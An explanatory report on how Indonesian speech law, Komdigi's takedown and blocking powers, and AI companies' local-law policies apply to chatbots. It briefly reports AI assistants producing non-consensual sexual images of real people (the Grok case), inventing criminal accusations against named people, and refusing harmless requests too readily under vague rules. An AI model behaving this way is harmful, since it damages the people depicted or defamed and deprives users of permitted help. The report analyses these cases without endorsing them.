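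The complaint rule doesn't remove the deterrent either, because a critic who is eventually acquitted may already have spent two weeks in a cell. A press article held by Perpustakaan DPR, parliament's library, argues that the Code and the new criminal procedure law, which took effect together, allow police to detain people directly if their criticism seems to be causing unrest. It reports that Amnesty International Indonesia worries this will discourage public participation.

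### Who has faced charges

Amnesty found that about three in four people charged under the ITE Law were convicted. The Institute for Criminal Justice Reform, a Jakarta research group, did an earlier count of cases under Articles 27 to 29 from 2016 to February 2020. Courts convicted in about 97% of those cases and imposed prison in 88%. The conviction rates probably differ because the institute counted finished cases, while Amnesty's count included people who were still awaiting a verdict or whose cases had been dropped. Both counts predate the 2025 rulings and the new Code, so neither is a good predictor of the outcome for a post made today.

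The defendants include many people who criticised someone powerful. Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan, then a senior minister, reported two human rights activists, Haris Azhar and Fatia Maulidiyanti, over a YouTube discussion of mining in Papua. A Jakarta court acquitted them in January 2024. In another case, Jakarta police named three authors as suspects for claiming that former president Joko Widodo's university diploma was fake. The police cited Articles 27A and 28(2), although a diploma has nothing to do with race or religion. The authors say they had not finished their book when they were named. They asked the Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) to exempt academics, researchers and activists who criticise officials in good faith. In *Putusan Nomor 50/PUU-XXIV/2026* (March 2026), the Court declared the petition inadmissible because it was unclear, and remarked that other people also criticise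 officials in good faith.

That case also involved Article 35 of the ITE Law, which matters for AI because it punishes creating or manipulating electronic information so that people will take it as authentic. The maximum sentence is 12 years in prison, twice the maximum for any offence in the table above. Article 622 does not repeal Article 35. AJI Indonesia (2025), the country's alliance of independent journalists, describes the arrest of a student on 6 May 2025 over a meme of President Prabowo and Joko Widodo that she posted on X. The police used Article 35 against her together with the ITE Law's article on indecency. An obvious caricature shouldn't fall under Article 35, which requires the image to pass as authentic. But image generators now produce realistic pictures by default, so a user who asks for satire may get something that looks like a news photograph.

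### An answer that nobody else sees

Suppose a user in Bandung asks an assistant for a cruel joke about her landlord's religion and shows it to no one. She has almost certainly committed no speech offence. Article 300 and the insult offences require the act to be public, while defamation and Articles 243 and 301 require an intention to make the contents known to the public. The notes to the 2024 amendment explain "known to the public" as accessible to a large gathering of people who mostly don't know one another. This explanation is attached to the article on indecency, but it is a sensible guide to the others, and a private chat with an assistant doesn't fit it.

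The old Article 28(2) was less clear, because it covered anyone who "distributed" or "transmitted" the material. Distributing means sending it to many people or parties, while transmitting means sending it to even one other party. On a literal reading, a company whose model sent a hateful paragraph to a single user had transmitted it. The 2025 ruling ended this reading by requiring the act to be public, and the Code's successor articles don't restore it.

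Henri Subiakto, a communication scholar quoted by Universitas Airlangga, objects to the words "for public knowledge" in the indecency article because people often share pornography privately, and the amendment makes that harder to prosecute. He is right about intimate images, because even one recipient can do serious harm. His objection applies poorly to jokes and arguments, since a religious insult that no believer hears hasn't hurt or incited anybody.

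A private chat can still become evidence. Under Article 43 of the ITE Law, investigators may ask the operator of an electronic system for information the system holds or generated, and Article 5 makes electronic records valid evidence. If the landlord joke later appears on Facebook, a log in which the user asked for "something that will make the neighbours throw him out" would be strong evidence of intent.

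Guidelines that the communications minister, the attorney general and the police chief signed in 2021 treated closed group chats, such as those of a family or an office, as outside the old defamation article. Posting in a WhatsApp group of eleven cousins is therefore fairly safe, but a neighbourhood group of 900 members, most of them strangers, probably counts as public.

### An answer the user posts

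A user is responsible for what she posts, whoever wrote it, but her liability depends partly on what she knew. Article 263 requires her to know that the report is false. Assistants sometimes invent facts, and if one wrongly tells her that soldiers have shot students at a nearby campus and she posts this believing it, she does not meet that requirement, even if a riot follows. She could still be liable under Article 264 if she knew that the report was unconfirmed and that such news causes unrest.

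A user's belief that a claim is true protects her only partly against a defamation charge. If the assistant invents a bribery conviction for a local official and she posts it in good faith, she hasn't committed slander, because she didn't know it was untrue. She may still have committed ordinary defamation, which requires only that she meant to attack his reputation with an accusation and wanted it to become public. Her best defence would be that she acted in the public interest. An assistant that produces unsourced criminal allegations about named people therefore exposes its users to a risk they can't see.

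The provider is much harder to prosecute. Under the Code, a person is liable for helping with a crime only if they do so deliberately, and a company that offers a general writing tool doesn't intend any particular post. That would change if it marketed an assistant for writing hate campaigns, or perhaps if staff knew that a particular customer was running such a campaign and did nothing.

Civil liability is a separate matter. AI companies' terms of service usually make users responsible for what they do with the output. Article 18A of the ITE Law, added by the 2024 amendment, puts such standard terms under Indonesian law if the user agreed to them from Indonesia, if the service is accessible there, or if the company aims an Indonesian-language product at Indonesians. The terms must be in clear Indonesian, so a clause buried in a long English document may protect a provider less well in Indonesia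 than it expects.

### A reply that the assistant posts itself

Grok, the assistant made by xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post, so its text reaches strangers without any human reading it first. The speech offences apply to "every person", which includes companies but not software, so Grok can't be a defendant.

The user who tagged the assistant can be held liable for what it wrote. Article 20 of the Criminal Code treats someone who commits a crime through an instrument as the perpetrator. If a man writes "@grok tell everyone why these people are vermin" under a photograph of an Ahmadi congregation, he wants a hateful public post and uses a tool to get it. Having the assistant write the post should not reduce his liability, just as having a printer print it would not.

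Responsibility is harder to assign when the request is innocent. Suppose a user tags Grok to ask who the cleric in a video is, and Grok replies with an invented accusation of child abuse. The user did not intend to attack anyone, and neither did xAI, at least not this cleric. The accusation is public and damaging, yet nobody has the state of mind that the offence requires.

The DPR compilation of the ITE Law defines an "electronic agent" as a component of an electronic system, run by a person, that acts on electronic information automatically. Grok fits this definition fairly easily. Under Article 21, whoever runs the agent bears the legal consequences of transactions made through it, unless they can show force majeure or fault by the user. Article 15 also makes operators of electronic systems responsible for running them reliably and securely, and according to the official note, there must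 be a legal subject who answers for the system.

But the drafters were thinking of commerce. If an airline's bot sells a ticket at the wrong price, the customer can use Article 21 to identify whom to sue. Although a false accusation isn't a transaction, the cleric could cite Articles 15 and 21 in a civil claim to show that xAI must answer for its own system. I think this is the fairest result, since only xAI could have tested the system or kept it from replying. A prosecutor can't apply the rule in the same way, because criminal law bans reasoning by analogy.

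Some Indonesian jurists would go further and make AI a legal subject, as companies already are, while others think the rules on electronic agents are enough. Legal personality would do little for the cleric, because Grok has no money to pay him and a court would still have to decide what it means for a model to intend an insult.

Corporate criminal liability is the remaining route. The Code allows courts to convict a company for an offence within its business, including on the ground that it failed to take the steps needed to prevent the offence. The 2026 adjustment law lets liability extend to managers and to those who gave the orders or held control. It caps a company's fine at category VI, or two billion rupiah, for offences with maximum sentences below seven years. The prosecutor would still have to prove the underlying offence, including intent, because the adjustment law permits conviction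 without fault only where a statute provides for it, and the speech articles don't. The case gets stronger if xAI knows after a complaint that the accusation is false and leaves it up for a month, because it can no longer say that the post was an accident.

An Indonesian company that lets an assistant answer customers publicly from the company's account would be in a weaker position than xAI, because it chose to publish without review, the post carries its name, and the police can easily summon its director. Against a foreign provider, the government is more likely to use Komdigi's power to order removals or block the service, as it did with Grok.

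## What can the government order an AI provider to remove or block?

Komdigi can order an online service to take down almost anything that breaks Indonesian law, usually within 24 hours. It can also block the whole service, as it did with Grok for three weeks in January 2026. But the ministry wrote its rules for posts and web pages, and they are awkward to apply to a chatbot that writes a new answer each time.

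### Who has to register

Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Informatics (now Komdigi) issued MR5 in November 2020. MR5 implements a 2019 government regulation, so companies must obey it despite its low rank. It doesn't mention AI, but its list of services that must register is broad enough to include AI assistants. A chatbot could count as an online conversation service, or as one that supplies information in text, sound or images.

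Foreign companies must register too if they offer their service in Indonesia or people use it there. They must report how many Indonesian users they have, how much money those users bring in and where they process data. They must also guarantee the authorities access to their systems and data for monitoring and law enforcement. A company that registers therefore agrees in advance to the kind of demand TikTok resisted in 2025.

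A registered company that gives wrong details gets a warning, then a suspension, and Komdigi blocks it only if it goes another week without replying. For a company that never registers, the only sanction in MR5 is a block.

Komdigi did warn OpenAI, but about registering ChatGPT rather than about what it writes. The ministry had raised the possibility of asking ChatGPT to register in February 2023, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Kominfo Talks of ChatGPT and PSE Regulations* (2023). In November 2025 it notified 25 unregistered services, including ChatGPT's website and app, Cloudflare, Dropbox and Duolingo, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia*. MLex's *Indonesia warns OpenAI, Cloudflare, 23 others over registration requirement* (2025) also reports the warning. Alexander Sabar, the director general who supervises digital services, said that companies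 that still did not register could lose access to the country, according to APSN (2025), a site that republishes Indonesian news in English.

Komdigi followed through on its threat against the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, which was on the same list, as Marketing-Interactive reported. From 25 February 2026 it restricted Wikimedia's login page because the foundation hadn't registered, and promised to restore the page after registration, according to VOI's *Komdigi Promises Wikimedia Access Will Return to Normal After PSE Registration*. It is unclear whether OpenAI has registered since the warning.

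### From a complaint to a block

MR5 prohibits content that breaks any Indonesian law, including the speech offences in the Criminal Code. It also prohibits content that causes "community anxiety" and disturbs public order, and lets ministries decide what that means. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2025 that "unrest" means physical disorder, but that ruling concerned a different provision, so a ministry could argue that online anger is enough under MR5.

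MR5 also prohibits telling people how to reach banned material. If a user in Makassar asks how to open a blocked website and the assistant explains how to use a VPN, the answer could count as prohibited content, even though most providers would treat the question as routine.

Anyone can ask for a removal, but the procedure depends on who asks:

| | Request from a member of the public | Request from a ministry, the police or a court |
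|---|---|---|
| Goes to | The ministry responsible for the subject; Komdigi directly only for pornography and gambling | Komdigi |
| Must include | The person's identity, reasons, a screenshot and a link | An official letter or court order, a legal analysis, a screenshot and a link |
| Company's deadline | 24 hours, or 4 if urgent | 24 hours, or 4 if urgent |
| If the company misses it | Komdigi may block the service after considering the company's reasons | Komdigi must block the service |

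Someone in Medan who is offended by a joke about Jesus would therefore have to go first to another ministry, presumably Religious Affairs, which would pass the request to Komdigi. This procedure is separate from a police report, so a joke can be taken offline even if the person who posted it is never charged.

The four-hour deadline applies to terrorism, child pornography and content that unsettles the public and disturbs public order. The first two categories are reasonably clear, but the third is so vague that an official could speed up the removal of almost any controversial post by calling it unsettling. An order sent from Jakarta at 3 p.m. reaches San Francisco around midnight and expires around 4 a.m. A provider without night staff who know Indonesian law will probably remove the post before checking the order.

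Internet providers carry out the blocks, and only the minister can order them to. To get a service unblocked, the company must send links and screenshots showing that the prohibited content is gone, along with a recommendation from an official body or a final court order. The ministry then has 48 hours to act on the request. It may refuse if it has already blocked the service more than three times.

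MR5 also lets the authorities demand data, usually within five days. Police need a court ruling to get the contents of communications, which should include a user's chats with an assistant, but they don't need one to get subscriber details. A ministry that wants data to supervise a company must explain its purpose and assess whether the request is proportionate. MR5 doesn't list a court ruling among the documents the ministry must attach, so users' chats have weaker protection from a regulator than from the police. Komdigi relied on this supervisory power against TikTok, according to VOI's *TikTok PSE List Signs Frozen For Not Fulfilling Data Requests*.

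### SAMAN and the fines

Under MR5, Komdigi can fine user-generated content platforms, such as X or TikTok, that ignore a removal order. A March 2024 decree set guidelines for the fines. According to Makarim & Taira S.'s *Update on Fines and Content Takedowns for Online Platforms in Indonesia* (2025), a second 2024 decree kept those guidelines and added SAMAN, the Content Moderation Compliance System, which handles removal notices and fines. The law firm lists pornography, gambling, terrorism, hate speech and false information among the content covered.

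Before SAMAN's trial began on 1 February 2025, *Indonesia to start social-media sanctions for illegal content* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reported that SAMAN can connect directly to platforms to detect and flag illegal content. If a platform misses the removal deadline, the ministry can send up to three warning letters about the fine, one every 24 hours, or every four hours in urgent cases. A platform that still doesn't remove the content or pay can lose access to Indonesia.

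In October 2025 Komdigi fined X 78.1 million rupiah, a little under US$5,000, over pornography. The ministry also complained that X had no office or liaison officer in Indonesia, according to APSN (2025). Digital Watch's *Indonesia fines Platform X for pornographic content violations* reports that X paid on 12 December through a representative in Singapore, after a third warning letter. The fine is trivial for X, and the possibility of a block gives it a much stronger reason to comply.

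Komdigi blocked 2.8 million items between 20 October 2024 and 16 September 2025, according to Databoks' *Kominfo blocks 2.1 million pieces of content until September 2025* (2025). About 2.1 million of them involved online gambling, mostly on websites and IP addresses rather than social media. VOI's *Keeping Digital Space, Komdigi Removes Hundreds Of Hazardous Content On Social Media* describes hundreds of complaints to social platforms. The ministry's totals are therefore a poor measure of how much religious or political speech it removes, because a few hundred orders against critics would barely change them but could matter a great deal to public debate.

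The totals also don't give a compliance rate, because they count what the ministry blocked and leave out orders that companies refused. Large platforms' transparency reports are more useful for that, since several break down government requests by country. But these reports mostly count posts, videos and links, so an order to make a chatbot stop giving a certain kind of answer doesn't fit them well.

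### What "removal" could mean for a chatbot

A removal order under MR5 has to include a link. A TikTok video has one, and once the company deletes the video, anyone can check that the link no longer works. An answer in a private chat has no public link unless the user creates one. Deleting the answer doesn't stop the assistant from writing something very similar for someone else.

MR5 doesn't make clear which kind of service a chatbot is. It defines a user-generated content service as one where users provide, view, upload or exchange the material. A chatbot's user supplies the question, but the company's model writes the answer, so on a natural reading ChatGPT is not such a service. OpenAI then couldn't claim the exemption from liability that MR5 offers to platforms that remove users' illegal posts. It also couldn't be fined for ignoring a removal order, so the main penalty would be a block.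 The definition covers Grok's replies on X, because they are posts on a user-content platform, but not the answers Grok gives in its own app.

A company that sells access to its model might argue that it is a cloud computing operator and therefore exempt from the removal procedure. If that argument succeeded, Komdigi would have to direct its order to the bank or publisher that built a chatbot on the model.

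Several measures could count as removal:

| Measure | What it does | Main weakness | Can it apply only in Indonesia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a saved chat or disable a shared link | Removes one copy | The model can write it again | Yes, for a shared link |
| Filter requests or answers | Stops many repeats | Misses rewordings and catches harmless requests | Yes |
| Add an instruction for Indonesian users | Steers the model away from a subject | The model may ignore it or refuse too much | Yes |
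| Switch off a feature | Stops a whole type of output | Lawful uses go too | Yes |
| Retrain the model | Changes the behaviour itself | Takes too long for a 24-hour deadline, and the result is uncertain | Not easily |
| Block the service | Cuts off ordinary access | Every user loses everything | Yes |

A narrow filter works well for some orders. If an assistant keeps inventing a child abuse conviction for a named cleric, the company can block answers that combine his name with the accusation, with little effect on other users. Jokes about Jesus are much harder to filter. A filter strict enough to catch most of them would also block Sunday school lessons, art history questions and requests for the joke that sent Ratu Thalisa to prison, including requests from journalists writing about her case.

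No filter would be perfect. If one stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts and 50,000 people try to get a banned joke, about 50 will succeed. But MR5 requires a company to "ensure" that its system contains no prohibited content, with no allowance for reasonable effort. A provider of a general-purpose chatbot can't fully meet that duty. This gives Komdigi a great deal of discretion, because it could find a breach at almost any provider whenever it looked. The rules for lifting a block have a similar flaw, since a screenshot of one harmless answer can't prove that the next will be harmless.

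The sensible reading would be that the company must disable any public copy and take reasonable steps to prevent close repeats. Nothing in MR5 prevents Komdigi from accepting this reading or obliges it to do so.

### The Grok block

In late 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images without the subjects' consent. Komdigi investigated and found that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against making pornography from photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*.

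The ministry blocked Grok on 10 January. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to Antara News, the state news agency. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* gives MR5 as the legal basis for the block. Malaysia also moved against Grok that weekend, and *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) describes the two countries as the first to act against Grok's ability to make deepfakes.

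Komdigi complained about missing safeguards, which removing a list of links could not have fixed. It seems to have treated the general duty to keep prohibited content out of a system as enough reason to block a chatbot over its design. On that reading, the ministry doesn't have to find a link for every generated image, and a provider can't assume it is safe from blocking just because it has obeyed every removal order.

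In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from creating such images in countries where they were illegal. X Corp then wrote to Meutya Hafid with its undertakings. Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* lists stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents.

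Komdigi announced Grok's conditional return over the weekend of 31 January and 1 February. The government described the return as "under strict supervision", according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Sabar promised to keep checking whether the measures worked and threatened to block Grok again if they didn't. Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026) quotes Sabar as saying X's letter didn't end the monitoring.

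Outsiders can't easily judge how that monitoring has gone, because the conditions, as reported, included no measurable standard, such as the share of test requests that Grok must refuse. Antara News' *Indonesia urges platforms to disclose AI, algorithm practices* (2026) reports that Komdigi was still calling on platforms in October 2026 to be more open about how they use AI. This suggests that the ministry can't easily see for itself how these systems work.

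The case shows that Komdigi will block an entire AI assistant and that a large American company will make changes to restore access. It is weak evidence of what would happen over blasphemy or criticism of the government. The sexual images had identifiable victims, and hardly anyone defends a right to make them. X could also solve much of the problem by limiting one feature. A provider ordered to stop jokes about religion would have to restrict ordinary writing, and it might reasonably believe that many of the jokes were lawful. It would also face criticism for obeying, which X didn't face over the images. Komdigi might be more hesitant, since blocking a popular assistant over a joke would be much harder to justify to the assistant's users.

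A closer comparison is Turkey, where a court in Ankara ordered blocks on some of Grok's replies on X in July 2025 after the assistant produced insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others. The authorities had identified about 50 posts, and prosecutors opened an investigation. A government can therefore act over insulting text alone. But these were public posts with their own links, so the court could treat them much like posts by a person and leave the rest of Grok available. The case doesn't show how a government would deal with the same insults in thousands of private chats.

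### Are these powers justified?

In making the government's case, Meutya Hafid presented SAMAN as a way to keep people safe online, especially children (Raidi, 2025, *Indonesia to Launch Content Moderation System 'SAMAN' in February 2025*). Sabar adds a sovereignty argument, that a country can't enforce its laws against a foreign company that has no office there and hasn't told the regulator who is in charge. X's delay in paying a small fine supports this point, as does the scale of online gambling, because prosecutors could never deal with two million items one at a time.

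Speed also matters to victims. A woman whose neighbours are passing around a fake nude photograph of her gains little from a court order six months later. A short deadline and a credible threat of blocking seem justified for material like this.

Critics mostly object to how much else the same powers cover. ARTICLE 19's *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021) criticises the regulation (MR5) for its overbroad scope and excessive penalties. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Expresses Concerns About and Calls on Indonesia to Reconsider the 'MR5'* (2021) complains that the ministry didn't consult the public adequately. The Jakarta Post's *Content moderation rule threatens freedom of speech* (2021) points out that MR5 offers limited due process and no appeal. It also recalls that a court found the government's 2019 internet shutdown in Papua unlawful. Courts can therefore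 rule against the government, but that ruling came after people had lost their connection.

SAMAN has added to these worries. Nenden, speaking for SAFEnet, expects it to make removal requests more automatic and more frequent, according to APSN (2025). Legal scholars Putra and Putri find that the system defines illegal content vaguely, gives the public little information and offers users weak remedies.

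The critics are right about the vague category of public disorder. The user usually loses most from a wrongful order, yet MR5 deals almost entirely with the ministry and the company. The company risks losing the whole Indonesian market if it refuses an order, and very little if it agrees to block one user's joke. The problem is worse with a chatbot because the user may not know that anything has been blocked. The author of a deleted post can at least see that it has gone and complain, but if a provider quietly adds a filter, a user who asks for a satirical poem sees only a refusal and may never learn that a ministry asked for the filter.

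Komdigi could fix much of this without giving up its power over gambling or sexual images. It could publish its orders, limit the four-hour deadline to terrorism and child abuse, and require court approval for orders about religion or politics. It could also tell providers what counts as removal for generated text.

### The AI rules still in draft

The government has been preparing two presidential regulations on AI, one on ethics and one setting out a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029. It planned to issue them in 2025 but postponed them to early 2026, according to Asia News Network's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (2025).

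A 27 January 2026 draft of the ethics regulation sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high and low risk, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Unacceptable uses include scoring citizens to decide which services they can get. High-risk systems include those that use health, financial or children's data, or that could significantly affect human rights. A chatbot that gives a public office's opening hours is low risk. A general assistant is harder to classify, because the same product might tell one user when the office opens and talk with another about their cancer diagnosis.

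The draft relies on companies assessing themselves and on ministries monitoring their sectors. It gives ministries and sector bodies two years to prepare and doesn't create a full system of licences or penalties. It would also let people report alleged ethics violations to a ministry, which could pass the complaint on to the company. This process is meant for problems such as bias, but Mondaq's account mentions nothing that would stop someone from using it to complain about a chatbot's joke. *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026) mentions a duty to label AI-generated content and reports experts' concern that the draft doesn't make clear who would enforce it.

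The roadmap is mostly about economic growth. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (2026), the government would use AI in its programmes, including the $15 billion free meals plan, under a draft seen by Reuters, and it believes its strategy could raise GDP by 12% by 2030.

American companies have lobbied on both drafts. In a February filing, BSA (2026), a software industry group, objected to the ethics draft's definition of AI, risk categories and incident reporting. In March, BSA (2026) asked for a public consultation before the government issued the regulation. Torres, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the roadmap but tied good AI rules to foreign investment and to Indonesia's hopes of joining the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Juwita (2026) reported in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* that by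 late June Komdigi had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president, and that the government was under pressure from American technology companies. These objections are mainly about business costs and legal certainty, so they wouldn't do much for a comedian worried about blasphemy.

The president had signed neither regulation by 20 October 2026, when *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (Wicaksono, 2026) described both as still in preparation, and there is no sign that he has signed either since. Both would rank above MR5, but a presidential regulation can't create criminal offences. The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argues that executive orders and decrees aren't enough for a technology this important.

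Some members of parliament agree. Commission I, which handles communications, was reported on 17 November 2026 to have proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, according to Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*. Bob Hasan, who chairs the body that draws up the programme, was open to putting the bill on the short-term list only if it already had an academic draft, the background study that accompanies a bill. Otherwise it would go on the medium-term list. Commission I is also still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills, so Komdigi will probably be applying MR5 to chatbots for some time yet.

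## What do AI companies say they do when local law differs from their own rules?

When a country bans material, technology companies usually withhold it there and leave it available everywhere else. Social platforms have done this since the early 2010s. OpenAI plans something similar for ChatGPT and promises to tell users whenever it leaves something out for legal reasons. But most of its promises cover only its own consumer products, so they may not help someone who uses an Indonesian company's chatbot.

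### How social platforms withhold a post

In September 2012 people in many Muslim countries protested against an online trailer for *Innocence of Muslims*, an amateur American film that mocks the Prophet Muhammad. Google, which owns YouTube, decided that the trailer broke none of YouTube's rules and left it up in most of the world, even after the White House asked it to look again. In Indonesia, where the video was illegal and the government wanted it blocked, Google hid it from local users. It also hid the video for a time in Egypt and Libya because of the violence there, although neither country had sent a legal order.

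Google didn't hide the trailer in Pakistan, and the government there blocked all of YouTube until January 2016. Indonesians lost access only to the trailer.

When a government asks Meta, which owns Facebook, to remove a post, Meta first checks the post against its own rules and deletes it worldwide if it breaks them. If the post doesn't break them, Meta considers whether the request is legally valid and may then hide the post only in the country concerned. Twitter, now X, announced in 2012 that it would replace a post withheld in a country with a notice saying so. Google, Meta and X have all published counts of government requests by country.

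These counts miss some government influence. If Komdigi reports a post and Meta finds that it breaks Facebook's own rules, Meta deletes it worldwide under those rules and doesn't count it as a legal restriction. A worldwide deletion that follows a ministry's complaint can therefore be harder to trace than a restriction that applies only in Indonesia.

An AI company can copy the country limit, the notice and the published count, but it often has to decide much earlier than a platform does. YouTube had a request about a particular video, which its lawyers could watch. An assistant has to decide whether a joke would break Indonesian law before writing it, usually without any order, so its provider has to guess how a court would judge text that nobody has complained about.

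### What OpenAI promises

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres and a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens, adapted to their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) partly answers the question of how much a government could customise by separating limits that apply everywhere from promises that apply only to products the company offers directly to consumers.

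OpenAI calls the limits that apply everywhere "red-line principles". It won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. Nor will it allow anyone to use them to manipulate people, exclude people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. These limits also apply to government partners, so an Indonesian ministry couldn't commission a version of ChatGPT that identified Ahmadis from their conversations.

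For consumer products, OpenAI adds that localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". In 1965 and 1966, for example, the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people they accused of being communists, and Indonesian schoolbooks long said little about it. Under this policy, a localized ChatGPT could discuss this period in informal Indonesian and explain what a student's textbook says, but it couldn't leave out the killings just because officials dislike the subject.

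The OpenAI (2025) version of the Model Spec from October of that year encourages other businesses to follow the consumer promises but doesn't require it:

| Commitment | ChatGPT and other OpenAI consumer products | Products that operators build |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution, mass surveillance or other severe harms | Yes | Yes |
| No manipulation or erosion of civic participation | Yes | Yes |
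| Protection of users' privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Yes | Encouraged |
| Localization changes tone but not facts | Yes | Encouraged |
| Openness about important rules and legal omissions | Yes | Encouraged, though the model's own instructions also require a notice |

### How the local-law rule works

The Model Spec tells the assistant to operate within "applicable local law for local deployments of models". If the law requires a change to an answer, the assistant must say so in that answer. It must state what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information. It must also label anything the law required it to add.

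Suppose a student in Yogyakarta asks ChatGPT for the main arguments for and against God's existence, and OpenAI has decided that Article 302 forbids giving the arguments against. (It probably doesn't, because the answer is private.) ChatGPT would give the arguments for God's existence and tell the student that it had left out the arguments against because of an Indonesian law on religion. The student would at least know what was missing and could look for it in a library.

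That reply would still have changed the balance of facts, which OpenAI promised localization wouldn't do. The Model Spec avoids this contradiction by saying that localization can't override its more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement omits this exception, although its promise about notices makes sense only if some content will be left out. The promise about balance is therefore best read as a limit on cultural and political requests. If so, a government that wants to change ChatGPT's answers has a reason to pass a law instead of making a request.

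OpenAI's rule on following local law is subject to its red lines, so it doesn't promise to obey every law. It says its models will still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse a request where the red lines require it. If the Indonesian government banned assistants from discussing a protest, ChatGPT should still tell someone how to wash tear gas out of their eyes. The red lines also rule out facilitating persecution, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a two-year sentence for a joke about religion counts as persecution. Laws against such speech are the kind it would most often have to apply in Indonesia.

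It is also unclear what "local deployment" means. The term plainly covers a special version for one country. It may or may not cover ordinary ChatGPT used in Jakarta, although according to the commentary beside the rule, the relevant law may depend on where the user and developer are. The rule also has no exception for secret orders. If Komdigi told OpenAI to filter a subject and keep the order secret, OpenAI would have to break either the order or its own promise.

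OpenAI only has to notify users when it removes something for legal reasons that go beyond its own rules. If ChatGPT declines the haircut joke because its training made it cautious, OpenAI doesn't have to mention Indonesian law. The absence of a notice therefore doesn't show that the law had no influence, since the company might have trained the model to be careful about religion partly to avoid trouble with governments.

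### Obeying the law without enforcing it

Even when ChatGPT complies with local law, a root rule forbids it to take on law enforcement as a goal of its own, such as through whistleblowing or vigilantism. It shouldn't report a user who asks for a joke about the Prophet, or question her about what she plans to do with it. OpenAI itself does monitor use, and after human review it may refer a case to the authorities if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, but a rude joke falls far short of that threshold.

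A different root rule requires the assistant to refuse help with "illicit behavior". Its examples include building a bomb and getting away with shoplifting, which are crimes almost everywhere. The rule doesn't cover acts that are crimes in only some countries, such as a comedy routine that is illegal in Indonesia but legal in Australia. The first draft of the Spec, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, more bluntly instructed the model not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". Applied literally in Indonesia, this would require an assistant to treat a request for an Ahmadi congregation's leaflet like a request for help with burglary. The later local-law rule, which provides for notices and accounts for users' ability to form their own opinions, fits this kind of speech much better.

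OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* list August 2026 changes on teenagers, false premises and a few other subjects. OpenAI introduced a larger revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganising the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged. Those principles contain the exception for legal compliance and a general commitment to be open about changes due to local law, so both should still hold.

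Mowshowitz objects to a change in the explanation of what root rules are for, which now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable laws and less on preventing physical harm. The change is modest, since the older version also mentioned breaking laws. But in a country with broad speech laws, giving "applicable laws" more weight could lead a model to refuse more often in unclear cases.

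### When another business runs the assistant

Many Indonesians will use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps. OpenAI says it wouldn't always make sense to insist on its consumer promises in those apps, and that users can always get a transparent experience from ChatGPT itself. This fallback is reasonable in most countries, but it would fail in Indonesia if Komdigi carried out its threat to block services that don't register.

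Operators can also change an assistant's point of view. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default, so the model should be even-handed unless a user or operator explicitly tells it otherwise. A Catholic publisher in Flores could tell its homework helper to answer from a Catholic perspective, and few people would object. A ministry could likewise tell a public information bot to defend the government. OpenAI promises not to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't apply to the ministry's instructions.

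An operator can't override the rule on legal notices but can easily avoid triggering it. If a news site in Jakarta instructs its bot to leave out criticism of Islam because of the Criminal Code, the bot should tell the reader what is missing. If the site instead instructs it to discuss only recipes and football, the bot can decline questions about such criticism as off topic. The site's lawyers may have written both instructions for the same reason, but only the first mentions the law.

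### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgment. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values for Claude to weigh, along with creative expression and access to information. Mowshowitz similarly says that OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. For the haircut joke, Claude might weigh a small chance of prison against the value of harmless comedy, then write the joke and mention the risk. That seems sensible, but it is harder to predict from the constitution than the result of a fixed rule.

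Under its constitution, Claude should by default tell users of operators' products what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. This tells users less than OpenAI's notice does, because they don't learn whether the law or the operator is responsible. However, this protection applies even when the operator's reason for the restriction is commercial.

Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. On its face, that would bar Komdigi from using Claude to find posts for SAMAN to flag. But the policy lets Anthropic adjust some of its restrictions by contract for certain government customers.

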